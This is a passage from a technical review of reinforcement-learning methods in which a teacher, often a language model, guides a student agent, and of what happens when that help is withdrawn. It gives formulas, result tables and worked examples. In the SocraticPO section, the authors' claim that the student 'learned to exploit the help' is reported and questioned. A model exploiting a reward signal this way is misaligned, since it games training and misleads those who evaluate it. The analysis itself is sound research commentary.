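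The agent must find a key and unlock the exit to leave a room in MiniGrid. The teacher, ChatGLM-turbo, reads a short description of what the agent sees and carries, then picks one of five ready-made skills: explore, go to, pick up, drop or open. A separate program turns the skill into a single move. In one version, the researchers ask the same question several times and treat the share of each answer as its probability. Suppose seven answers in ten are "go to the blue key", which requires a step forward, and three are "go to the red key", which requires a left turn. The advice then assigns a probability of 0.7 to stepping forward and 0.3 to turning left.

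The student learns from this advice and the environment reward together by minimising

L = L_RL + λD

where L_RL is the ordinary PPO loss, D measures how far the student's action probabilities are from the teacher's, and λ is the weight of the advice. When λ reaches 0, only ordinary PPO is left.

Zhou and colleagues found three kinds of mistake in the teacher's choices:

- Incorrect choices make the agent fail, for example by sending it into lava.
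- Inefficient choices waste steps, such as exploring further when the key and door are already in view. The agent may then run out of time.
- Inconsistent choices are impossible to carry out, such as picking up a second key while still holding the first.

The table shows success rates over 1,000 test runs. The last column is for an agent that learned to use ready-made skills without a language model.

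| Task | Teacher alone | Student alone | Skills, no language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key, one door | 100% | 96.4% | 96.0% |
| Lava in the room | 54.6% | 90.9% | 85.1% |
| Key must match the door's colour | 46.8% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| Two possible exits | 37.2% | 93.1% | 98.0% |

On the colour-matching task, the student reached an average return of 0.77, compared with 0.52 for the teacher. The paper's table of final results gives 0.78 and 0.40 instead. The teacher might suggest the red key when the door was blue, and the student learned from the environment reward that this didn't work.

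In these rooms, the language model mostly saved training time. The agent with no language model (last column) ended up about as good as the student, and slightly better with two exits. But it needed more than 10,000 training iterations, while the student stopped receiving advice after 2,000.

The language model's help mattered more in a simulated home, where a robot had to drive to a table and pick up an object. The student succeeded in 69% of 100 tests, compared with 12% for the agent without a language model. The teacher alone succeeded in 62%, which is too close to 69% to show that the student was better.

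### How the teacher's weight should fall

Zhou and colleagues reduced λ from 10 to 0.1 over the first 1,000 iterations, held it at 0.1 for another 1,000, and then set it to 0. On the colour-matching task they also tried three simpler schedules: holding λ at 0.1 before setting it to 0, reducing it linearly from 10 to 0 over 1,000 iterations, and doing the same over 2,000. All three failed, although according to the argument for annealing, the best policy is the same under all four schedules once the advice stops.

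Zhou and colleagues suggest that the student's behaviour becomes unstable for a while when the teacher is removed, and that a long period of weak advice eases the change. Some arithmetic supports the claim about weak advice. When λ falls linearly over 2,000 iterations, it is at or below 0.1 for only the last 20, compared with 1,000 iterations under the schedule that worked. The constant schedule has the long weak period but lacks the strong start, so the student may need both. The comparison covers a single task, and someone with a new task would have to find a suitable schedule for it.

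In a different setting, the speed of removal mattered less than how the advice reached the agent. Tholl, El-Mezouar and Al Mallah (2025), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, trained agents to defend a simulated computer network by analysing, repairing or isolating machines. Their teacher was an agent that had already trained for 100 episodes, not a language model, so this was a test of removal alone. They ran each method ten times.

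Neither giving the agent extra reward for agreeing with the teacher nor adding the teacher's recommendation to its input noticeably helped. Two other methods helped. Action masking, which lowers the probability of every action except the recommended one, raised rewards to about 50 from the start, but they dropped to about 40 as the mask was removed, even gradually. With an imitation loss like the one in LLM4Teach, agents matched the teacher by about episode 20, whether the advice then stopped suddenly or faded. An unaided agent matched the teacher at about episode 110 and had caught up with the guided agents by about episode 180.

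A sudden stop did little harm here, whereas LLM4Teach was very sensitive to its schedule. One likely reason for the difference is that the network simulator gives rewards often, so an agent that loses its teacher can keep learning from the next few steps. In a room where the only reward is for opening the exit, an agent that isn't yet competent may have nothing to learn from.

### One recommended action or several

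Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making*, used a language model as the teacher. The model had 8 billion parameters and extra training on cybersecurity text. It was the best of four candidates, although it scored only 45.5 out of 100 on the selection test. The researchers combined masking with an imitation loss. The model's advice had full weight for the first 32 episodes, then lost a quarter of that weight every eight episodes, so the agent acted without advice from episode 64.

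At first, the model recommended a single action at each step. After 80 episodes of learning only from this advice, an agent assigned one action a probability of 99.96%. An agent that had trained by itself for 10,000 episodes assigned its most likely action 54.86%.

Such certainty is hard to undo. The agent tries a different action only about once in 2,500 visits to a state like this, and even if it finds a better one, PPO limits how fast the policy can change. If the better action starts with a probability of 0.03% and each update raises that by a fifth, the usual limit, reaching 50% takes 41 updates.

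In a second version, the program read the model's probabilities for every action and every machine, and multiplied them. If the model gave 0.6 to "restore" and 0.5 to a particular server, the advice gave 0.3 to restoring that server. After the handover, agents trained this way earned an average reward of about 68, versus about 59 for agents trained on single actions. The student in LLM4Teach also learned faster from probabilities than from single answers on the task with two exits, which makes sense because a single answer doesn't show that both exits work.

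Guided agents began at a reward of about 55, compared with 25 for the unaided agent. The unaided agent caught up at about episode 4,800, and the final policies were comparable. The early advantage could still be what matters for a network that can't tolerate thousands of episodes of bad decisions.

Agents trained on single actions also became erratic between about episodes 5,200 and 6,600, more than 5,000 episodes after the last advice. Tholl and colleagues suspect that the overconfident policy left by the teacher was the cause. If they are right, 64 episodes with the teacher had a remarkably long-lasting effect, but other causes are hard to exclude after such a long gap.

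### Following advice without learning it

An agent can carry out good advice for a whole training run and learn almost nothing from it. The clearest evidence comes from Bonetta, Merler and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy*. In their method, SAGE, the agent asks a vision-language model what to do only when it is uncertain. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the policy, divided by its largest possible value:

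H = −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s) / ln N

where N is the number of actions. H is 1 if all actions are equally likely and 0 if the agent is certain. With four actions and probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, H is 0.68. On most tasks the agent asks when H is above 0.75, so here it would act alone. On a card-matching task the threshold is 0.25, and it would ask.

When the agent queries the language model, the program carries out the model's suggestion. PPO leaves that step out of its policy update, because the update assumes that the policy chose the action. The step instead affects the policy through a separate imitation term. This term has the same form as LaGO's penalty for disagreeing with the model, but it has more weight if the critic estimates that the action turned out well. The critic learns from every step, including those that PPO leaves out of the policy update.

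Bonetta and colleagues removed the imitation term to test whether experiencing good actions was enough. They also ran this test with a rule-based teacher, to rule out bad advice as the cause of any failure. All scores are for the agent acting alone in layouts it had not trained on. The maximum score is 10 for the arithmetic task and at most 1 for the others.

| Task | PPO, no teacher | Rule-based teacher, with imitation | Rule-based teacher, no imitation |
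|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a frozen lake | 0.000 | 0.697 | 0.000 |
| Match card suits | 0.007 | 0.663 | 0.000 |
| Make 12 from two cards | 0.000 | 10.000 | −3.037 |
| Fetch a named object | 0.075 | 0.456 | 0.020 |
| Go to a named door | 0.131 | 0.268 | 0.000 |
| Pass through a gap in lava | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.000 |

The most striking result is in the last row, where PPO with a good teacher and no imitation learned nothing useful, even though it learns to get past the lava without any help. An untrained policy is uncertain almost everywhere, so the teacher takes over at almost every step. Those steps don't update the policy, so it stays uncertain and the teacher keeps taking over. The critic improves but doesn't choose actions. When the teacher is removed for the test, the agent has to rely on a policy that has barely been trained.

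This collapse results partly from SAGE's design, since PPO discards the guided steps. The guided MountainCar agent kept its skill without a separate imitation term because soft actor-critic could learn directly from the guided steps. An agent therefore doesn't necessarily need an imitation term, but its policy needs some way to learn from the advice.

The network-defence experiments had similar results. Masking changes which actions the agent takes, and performance fell when the mask faded. Adding an imitation loss to the mask made the transition smooth. Tholl and colleagues also tried combining the mask with the recommendation as an extra input, again using a trained agent as the teacher. Those agents did well while the mask determined their actions, but when the guidance stopped they fell below agents that had never had a teacher. An analysis of which inputs influenced their choices found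 no sign that they had learned to use the recommendation.

This last result is relevant to hints, which Jain and Grossmann never switched off permanently. But the loss of the mask probably explains most of the drop in the network experiment, so it is still unclear how an agent that relied on hints alone would cope without them.

### Students that outperform their teachers

SAGE's best result with a language model was on the card task, in which the agent has to choose the card with the right suit five times in a row and a mistake sends it back to the start. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0 when acting alone, but the student it taught scored the maximum of 1.000.

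A weak teacher can still be useful here because the task requires several correct choices in a row. A model that picks the right card 60% of the time gets five in a row only about 8% of the time. If its mistakes vary, a student that sees thousands of its answers can learn what those answers have in common, much as the scorers trained on Llama 3's rankings became more accurate than the rankings.

A comparison in the same paper supports this explanation. Bonetta and colleagues also trained a student with DAgger, an older method in which the student copies the teacher's answers and ignores the environment reward. That student scored 0.993, so imitation alone was enough to overtake the teacher on this task. DAgger did poorly on the other tasks, so the explanation doesn't extend to all of them. Weighting the imitation by the critic's estimates, which should help the student reject bad advice,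 made no consistent difference.

A model's own performance is a poor guide to how well it teaches. On the arithmetic task, Gemma 3 27B scored −3.4 and its student scored a perfect 10, while Qwen scored 0.175 and its student scored 0. On the frozen lake, Gemma often suggested sensible moves towards the goal but failed to reach it. Such advice can lead a student to its first reward, after which it can learn the rest.

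Advice can also harm an agent that doesn't need it. In the lava room, PPO scored 0.945 by itself, 0.688 with Qwen as teacher, and 0 with a teacher that chose at random. On the object-fetching task, the student scored 0.122 and Qwen scored 0.310, so much of Qwen's ability did not transfer to the student's policy. These scores are each agent's best during training, averaged over three runs. Small differences could easily be chance, such as the rise from 0.131 to 0.147 with Qwen's help on the task of reaching a named door.

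Bonetta and colleagues also tested more thoroughly than most whether extra training would close the gap, giving PPO 5 million steps instead of 100,000. It still scored close to zero on the frozen lake, card and arithmetic tasks, while agents with the rule-based teacher scored 0.997, 1.000 and 10. On these tasks, the agent needed guidance to find a solution even within 5 million steps. The longer test did not use a language model, so it shows how much good advice can help, but not how often a model's advice is good enough.

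### How often the agent has to ask

On the six simpler tasks, SAGE's agent queried the model on 1.2% to 13.3% of its 100,000 training steps. The rate was highest on the card task, where new combinations of cards kept the agent uncertain for longer. In a more complex household simulation, the rate reached 26.9%.

A falling number of queries means only that the agent has become more confident, not that it has become more independent. The arithmetic task had the fewest queries, almost all at the start, yet the agent taught by Qwen scored 0. An agent that copies a mistake becomes sure of it and stops asking, so only a test without the model can show whether an agent that has stopped asking can do the task on its own.

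MIRA needs far fewer queries because it stores the answers. It makes about seven of its roughly 30 queries before training, when the language model suggests subgoals and short sequences of moves for MIRA's memory. It makes the rest during training, and only after several episodes in which nothing the agent did resembled anything in the memory. The agent's own successes replace stored sequences that earned less reward, and the program deletes most entries that go unused for 100 episodes.

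A filter called the screening unit checks each of the model's answers during training. If the probability of each word is available, the filter rejects answers whose word probabilities have a geometric mean below 0.65. Three words with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 have a mean of (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4)^(1/3) = 0.66, so the answer passes despite one very doubtful word. If the probabilities are hidden, the program asks the model three times and requires two matching answers. Like other agreement checks, this misses mistakes that the model repeats. In a separate test with four answers per question, requiring two, three or four to match changed early learning but made little difference to the final result.

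Nourzad and Joe-Wong then varied the number of queries allowed during training on the standard key-and-door task. All the MIRA agents started with the same memory.

| Agent | Final return |
|---|---|
| PPO, no language model | 0.009 |
| MIRA, no queries during training | 0.295 |
| MIRA, 10 queries during training | 0.902 |
| MIRA, 20 queries during training | 0.910 |

The first ten queries tripled the final return. The next ten hardly changed it, but they made the agent efficient sooner. MiniGrid gives smaller rewards for slower solutions, and the agent with 20 queries had a return of 0.851 when its success rate first passed 90%, compared with 0.284 for the agent with ten.

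Of these results, the row with no queries is the closest to losing the model during training, although the model's absence was planned and began before the first episode. The agent kept its memory and did much better than PPO, but its return was two-thirds lower than it would have been with ten more answers.

On key-and-door layouts that neither had trained on, MIRA succeeded 95.3% of the time and LLM4Teach 97.0%. Nourzad and Joe-Wong found no statistically significant difference, but there were so few runs that the 95% interval for the difference in return ran from −0.18 to +0.21, which doesn't rule out a difference large enough to matter.

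### Poor advice late in training

The bonus that MIRA adds to the advantage for steps that match its memory is part of a longer formula:

Ã = ηA + ξU

Here A is the ordinary advantage and U is the bonus before weighting. During training, η rises towards 1 and ξ falls towards 0.

U also depends on how similar the step is and how far the two subgoals overlap. In the earlier door-check example, a perfect match gave a bonus of 0.45. If only the direction differs, the similarity falls to 0.7 and U to 0.315. If the confidence and estimated reward stay the same but the stored sequence is for going to the key and the agent is now picking it up, the subgoals share one element out of three, so a step that matches perfectly earns only 0.15.

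Nourzad and Joe-Wong prove two main results about this formula. The first concerns early training, when the critic's advantages are close to zero. The size of the update is then at least

ξ · ‖g_U‖ − (a small term)

where g_U is the update that the memory alone would produce. So the policy keeps moving even before the agent has found a reward. The theorem guarantees the size of this movement and not its direction, so a memory full of bad suggestions would also keep the policy moving.

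The second result is that late in training, as ξ vanishes, MIRA's update approaches that of ordinary PPO, and any policy at which PPO would stop changing is one at which MIRA would stop too. The memory then no longer influences the agent's updates, but the agent can still get stuck at a policy that never opens the door, since such a policy gives PPO no reward to learn from. The theorem doesn't rule out that bad advice has led the agent there.

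The late switch from o4-mini to Gemini 2.5 Pro, described earlier, tested this stage and did little harm. But the researchers switched off the filter at the same time, so the result doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. It also provides little evidence about losing the model, because the agent kept receiving answers.

### Delay, cost and lost connections

In the network-defence study, the language model took about 3.69 seconds to produce a new answer on a high-end Nvidia processor, while the trained agent chose an action in milliseconds. At 3.69 seconds per query, a method that queries the model at every step would take more than four days to make 100,000 queries, and SAGE would take about 14 hours to make the 13,251 queries it used on the card task.

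Nourzad and Joe-Wong found that querying the language model during training slowed each MIRA run, but the agent still reached a return of 0.5 sooner in wall-clock time because it wasted less time exploring.

These measurements include the time spent waiting for the language model, but not the harm that the delay could cause. In the network simulator, attacker and defender take turns, so the attacker does nothing while the language model writes its answer. On a real network, the defender might lose the recommended machine before the advice arrived. A moving robot has the same problem, since advice about what was in front of it four seconds ago may no longer apply.

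This delay no longer affects the trained students of LLM4Teach and SAGE, or the network defenders, because they don't query a language model. Other agents still need access to one after training, including the agent in a 2024 method by Hu and colleagues, which Zhou and colleagues describe. That agent uses reinforcement learning to decide when a query is worthwhile, which avoids unnecessary queries. SAGE makes a similar decision with a fixed threshold, and only during training.

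An agent that learns when to ask the model for help could be vulnerable to an outage even if it rarely asks. If it asks only in situations it can't handle alone, a lost connection would affect exactly those situations. Suppose it asks on 2% of its steps, mostly at locked doors. Without the model, it might still walk through open rooms but fail at nearly every lock.

All five studies planned their removals, most on a schedule chosen to make the change easy, and none reports an unplanned outage in operation. The closest case is the abrupt stop in the network-defence comparison, where agents trained with an imitation loss coped well. But those agents had a teacher trained on the same task, received frequent rewards, and could keep learning after the teacher was removed. A deployed agent with a fixed policy would have none of these advantages.

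## Removing the helper when the agent is itself a language model

Researchers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, mostly to answer questions but increasingly to carry out multi-step tasks. These agents can read, so help can be as simple as a sentence in the prompt, such as a hint or an explanation of a mistake. The helper is usually another language model or a copy of the agent, and the aim is to train an agent that does well without help.

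### When every attempt fails

Most of this work uses group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, a relative of PPO that needs no critic. The model attempts the same problem several times, often eight, and each attempt gets a reward r. The advantage of an attempt is

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation come from the attempts at that problem. If two of eight attempts are right and earn 1 each, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right attempts then have an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

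When a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

s = 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is over 99% when p is 0.5 but less than 8% when p is 0.01. The model therefore learns least from the hardest problems, much as an untrained agent learns little in the key room.

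A hint can raise p enough to produce some successes, but the reward then reinforces solving the problem with the hint. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LANPO*, tested the extreme case by showing a model the correct answer to each maths problem during training. The model's training accuracy rose sharply, but its test accuracy was no better than with plain GRPO.

### Paying less for guided answers

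*SocraticPO* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model, Qwen3-4B, on undergraduate-level science questions. The model first answers alone. If it is wrong, a teacher reads the attempt and explains the mistake, and the model tries again with the explanation in its prompt.

A correct first answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. A correct later answer earns the average reward of all earlier attempts in the batch. Suppose a batch has 100 questions and the student gets 60 right on the first attempt. The average is 0.60, so a correct second answer earns 0.60. If 20 of the 40 second attempts are right, the total reward is 60 + 12 = 72 over 140 attempts, so a correct third answer earns 72/140, or about 0.51.

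The training algorithm, Reinforce++, compares rewards across the whole batch. The table shows how far each reward lies from the batch average after two rounds.

| Answer | With reward decay | With full reward for guided answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right first time | +0.49 | +0.43 |
| Right after guidance | +0.09 | +0.43 |
| Wrong | −0.51 | −0.57 |

If the guidance had led to correct answers on all 40 questions, the average would have stayed at 0.60, and guided answers would have had an advantage of zero. The student therefore learns less from answers that needed the teacher's help as that help becomes more reliable.

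The student's average accuracy was 0.7388 without a teacher. The next table shows the results with two teachers, one of which is the same model as the student.

| Reward for guided answers | Qwen3-4B as teacher | Qwen3.5-27B as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.7188 | 0.7057 |
| Reduced by a fixed factor of 0.8 per round | 0.7406 | 0.7259 |
| Average reward so far | 0.7498 | 0.7624 |

With full reward, the student did worse with either teacher than with no teacher, and worst with the stronger one. Liu and colleagues conclude that the student learned to exploit the help. But it had no direct incentive to fail on purpose, because a failed first attempt earned 0 whatever came later. More likely, the guided answers dominated the training. Without decay, accuracy after guidance rose faster early on, but little of this gain carried over to unaided answers.

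In one control, a fixed request to try again replaced the teacher's explanations, and accuracy was only 0.7064. This complicates the account above, because repeated attempts may themselves lower accuracy, and useful explanations would then have to offset that loss.

Giving the teacher the correct answers also made the student worse in most cases. The teacher's prompt included an instruction not to reveal the answer, but the teacher's hints could still give away too much.

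### Measuring dependence on a hint

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents HiLL, a method that trains a second model to write hints whose benefit to the student model lasts after the hints are removed. When the student fails all eight attempts at a maths problem, the second model reads one failed attempt and a reference solution, then writes four hints. The student then makes eight new attempts with each hint.

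To compare the hints, the method uses hint reliance, which measures how much more likely a solution becomes when the hint is present:

ρ = ln π(τ | q + h) − ln π(τ | q)

Here τ is the solution, q is the question, h is the hint, and π is the probability that the student writes that solution. If the probability is 0.02 with the hint and 0.01 without it, ρ is ln 2 = 0.69. If the probability without the hint is instead 0.0001, ρ is ln 200 = 5.3.

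Let p_h be the student's success rate with the hint and p its success rate without it. The average of ρ over correct hinted solutions equals ln(p_h/p) plus a KL divergence, which can't be negative. The average is therefore at least ln(p_h/p), which gives

p ≥ p_h · exp(−average ρ)

If the student succeeds half the time with the hint and its average reliance is 0.69, it must succeed at least 25% of the time without the hint. If average reliance is 5.3, that minimum falls to 0.25%. This bound applies to the student before it learns from the hinted solutions. It is a further assumption that the student also learns more from low-reliance solutions, and only training can test it.

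In practice, Xia and colleagues divide ρ by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the solution. A 500-token solution with a reliance of 0.1 per token has a total reliance of 50, at which the bound guarantees almost nothing. The per-token figure is useful for ranking hints, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will succeed without them.

The score for a hint is

s × exp(−reliance per token / 0.3)

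where s is the chance of a mixed group, using the success rate with the hint. A negative reliance counts as zero. The table compares two invented hints.

| Hint | Right attempts | Reliance per token | s | Second factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the equations | 4 of 8 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Names a strategy | 1 of 8 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.59 |

The second hint wins, although it helps the student less at the time. The student trains on its attempts with the winning hint, and the hint writer learns from the scores of all four.

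Published examples show the same pattern. For a geometry problem, HiLL produced an 18-word hint that suggested introducing a parameter and then eliminating it. With that hint, about one attempt in eight succeeded. A version scored only on s produced a 108-word hint that defined the points and told the student which equations to write, and about three attempts in eight succeeded with this one.

The measure can still miss a leak. Another HiLL hint, for a problem about the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid, includes the phrase "a result just above 25", and the answer is exactly 25. A leaked number may affect only a few tokens of a long solution, so dividing by the solution's length could hide the leak.

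The next table gives average accuracy on six maths tests, all without hints.

| Training | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no hints | 21.9 | 41.1 |
| HiLL, scored only on s | 23.7 | 42.7 |
| HiLL, full score | 24.6 | 44.2 |

Hints helped here even without a penalty for reliance, and the penalty added another 0.9 and 1.5 points. These gains are small, and Xia and colleagues reported each model's most accurate checkpoint, which tends to inflate the results. Each training step also took 2.6 to 3.8 times as long as with GRPO.

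### When to stop helping

Hints did no harm in HiLL, probably in part because the student trained on only one hinted group for each failed problem. *Teach to Learn* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept all four hinted groups, which gave the student 32 hinted attempts for every eight unaided ones. Using more hints per problem sped up early learning, but accuracy without hints later declined. The updates from hinted and unaided attempts were often nearly at right angles, so getting better with hints did little to improve performance without them.

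Their method, HATCH, reduces the weight on hinted attempts as the student improves. Let N be the share of problems on which every unaided attempt fails, and M the share with mixed results. The weight is proportional to

(N / (N + M))⁵

If N is 60% and M is 20%, this equals 0.24. If N is 20% and M is 60%, it is 0.001, so the hints have almost no influence once unaided attempts give the student enough to learn from. The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy without hints, averaged over nine maths tests.

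| Weight on hinted attempts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No hints (GRPO) | 47.58% |
| Constant | 44.96% |
| Linear decrease | 48.25% |
| Exponential decrease in stages | 51.25% |
| Based on N and M | 53.76% |

Giving the hints a constant weight did more harm than good. As with LLM4Teach, the schedule mattered a great deal, and decreasing the weight linearly lost most of the possible gain.

*RISE-RL* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested removing the helper on questions without a single right answer. During training, a judge model checks each of the student model's answers against a list of criteria. For part of the training, the student also writes answers with up to five often-missed criteria in its prompt. If such an answer scores above the student's unaided average, the student learns to produce it from the original prompt, without the criteria.

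The table shows how the time of removal affected Qwen3-14B on health questions.

| Guidance removed at | HealthBench (judge model) | LLMEval-Med (judge model) | MedQA (exact match) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 57.92 | 76.40 | 78.22 | 70.85 |
| Step 20 | 58.51 | 76.82 | 80.67 | 72.00 |
| Step 40 | 59.26 | 77.54 | 80.38 | 72.39 |
| Step 60 (default) | 59.44 | 78.31 | 81.57 | 73.11 |
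| Step 100 | 59.15 | 76.22 | 80.59 | 71.99 |
| Never | 55.96 | 76.98 | 80.23 | 71.06 |

On average, guidance that never stopped was barely better than none. But much of the evidence for removing guidance comes from HealthBench, which is scored by a judge model. On MedQA, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, permanent guidance achieved about 60% of the default's gain. The gap of 1.3 points is not much larger than the variation of about one point between repeated tests of the same model.

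Choosing when to remove the guidance may not take much tuning. Hou and colleagues also tried removing it as soon as the training reward had risen by 0.1. With a smaller model, this worked as well on writing tasks as removing it at a hand-picked step, and slightly better on science questions.

They also reproduced RuscaRL, an earlier method that trains the student directly on prompts containing the criteria. Its reward collapsed after about 100 steps, when most of the criteria disappeared from the prompts, and had only partly recovered by step 500. Some of that drop is unsurprising, since the earlier rewards were for answers written with help. More worryingly, after training on writing tasks, Qwen3-14B scored 42.78 on a final creative-writing test, down from 64.94 before any training. A judge model scored this test too, but small judging errors are unlikely to explain a 22-point drop.

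### Four branches from one checkpoint

*RELAY* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest test of removing the helper. The student, Qwen3-1.7B, learned to answer medical questions. Its teacher was a frozen copy of the starting model that could also read the marking criteria. At each token of the student's answer, the teacher supplied only its probabilities for the next token. The student learned to bring its own probabilities closer to the teacher's while also training with GRPO.

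At step 200, the researchers split the run into four. Each gain below is the average score over steps 360 to 390 minus the score just before the split.

| Teacher after step 200 | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Removed | 5.06 |
| Kept at about a third of its weight | 4.11 |
| Replaced by a copy of the current student | 3.76 |
| Kept at full weight | 2.88 |

The four runs had the same history, so differences in earlier training can't explain the result. For about the first 60 steps, they stayed within 0.8 points of each other, and the run with the weakened teacher was briefly ahead. A shorter experiment would not have shown the benefit of removal.

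The judge that scored these gains also supplied the training reward, so some of the improvement could reflect a better fit to that judge's scoring. In a separate set of runs, a different judge, GPT-5.1, gave 46.38 to a student whose teacher was removed at step 200, 44.17 to one trained with its teacher throughout, and 42.15 to one trained with GRPO alone. The second judge makes the result more credible, but it is still a language model checking the same kind of criteria, and each figure comes from a single training run.

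Zheng and colleagues also propose a rule for when to switch off the teacher. The program compares the average gap between teacher and student over the last 20 steps with the average over the 20 steps before. When the decrease stays below 5% for five checks in a row, the program switches off the teacher. A fall from 0.200 to 0.192, for example, is a 4% decrease. In the medical run, the rule switched off the teacher at step 171, and the student reached 46.77. With the same settings, the rule took effect between steps 122 and 159 in three other combinations of model and subject.

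The student was still far behind its teacher at that point. At step 140, the teacher scored 90.5 when it could see the criteria while writing answers, and the student scored 40.4 without them. Imitation stopped because, from step 100 on, its updates were almost at right angles to those from the reward, so moving closer to the teacher did little to raise the reward.

### Handing back control during a task

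In a task with many steps, a teacher can also intervene during part of an attempt. *VH-GPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, where an agent has to buy a product that fits a request. The environment checks success, so the results don't depend on a judge model.

The teacher intervenes only when all eight attempts at a task fail. Suppose the agent in the key room keeps walking past the key. The method then works as follows:

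1. The program restores a late state from one of the failed attempts.
2. The teacher takes over. It turns back, picks up the key, walks to the door and opens it. If it fails, the program tries again from earlier states.
3. The program returns to points along the teacher's route and lets the student continue from each. It looks for the earliest point from which the student succeeds, and confirms it with new attempts. Here, that might be the moment after the pickup.
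4. The student learns to imitate the teacher's moves up to that point and its own successful moves afterwards. It also learns to prefer the teacher's action where the two first differed.

The table shows the success rates of students with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, acting alone and averaged over three runs.

| Training | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
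| GRPO | 59.4% | 71.6% | 78.1% | 71.6% |
| GraphGPO | 92.7% | 75.5% | 94.5% | 78.4% |
| VH-GPO | 94.8% | 77.3% | 95.6% | 79.7% |

VH-GPO's gains over GRPO are large, but GraphGPO achieved most of them without a teacher, by assigning credit to actions more precisely. VH-GPO leads GraphGPO by only one to two points, and on WebShop the results varied by about three points between runs. However, the teacher's help added less than 3% to the text that the models had to generate in the 7B experiments. The teacher had only 1.5 billion parameters, so a small model can help a larger one.

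Tests of the handover with variants of the 1.5B agent on ALFWorld favour a short intervention. When the teacher finished the task itself, success fell from 94.8% to 87.0%. The longer takeover explains only part of this drop, because this variant also left out learning from the student's own successful moves, and that omission alone lowered success by 4.2 points. In a cleaner comparison, control returned to the student at a randomly chosen later point from which it could also succeed, and success fell to 90.1%.

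Leaving out imitation of the teacher's moves reduced success the most, to 80.5%. As with SAGE, the agent had to learn from the guided steps themselves.

### From answering questions to acting

Only VH-GPO was tested on multi-step action.

| Method | Task | Source of the final scores |
|---|---|---|
| SocraticPO | Science questions | Correct answers |
| HiLL, HATCH | Mainly maths problems | Correct answers |
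| RISE-RL | Health, science, writing and chat | Judge models, and correct answers on two tests |
| RELAY | Medical and science questions | Judge models |
| VH-GPO | Household tasks and shopping | The environment |

Some of the findings should carry over to control. GRPO gets no signal from a group of identical rewards on any task, so the reason for helping after repeated failure is the same. The risk that a student improves mainly at using help doesn't depend on judge models, since it also appeared in SocraticPO and HATCH, where a program could check the answers.

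The best time to remove a helper may not carry over from maths problems to interactive tasks. A hint about a maths problem stays valid until the student finishes, but an instruction such as "go left" can be wrong one step later. Wang and colleagues note that in interactive tasks such as tool use, new observations can change what guidance the agent needs at each step. For these tasks, it may be better to base the decision to remove the helper on the agent's own success. Zheng and colleagues describe RetireOPD, a method for multi-step agents that keeps the teacher at least until the student's success rate reaches 90% of the teacher's.

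Small losses also add up over a long task. If removing the helper lowers the chance that each action is correct from 99% to 97%, the success rate on a task that needs 30 correct actions in a row falls from 74% to 40%. Removing a hint also changes the layout of the prompt, and the experiments on prompt overfitting suggest that this alone could disrupt an agent that reads its prompt at every step.

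VH-GPO avoids some of these problems because its student practises finishing the task without further help. But the method has to restore earlier states exactly and try several continuations from each. This is possible in a simulator, but not after a robot has dropped a glass or an agent has placed an order on a real website.
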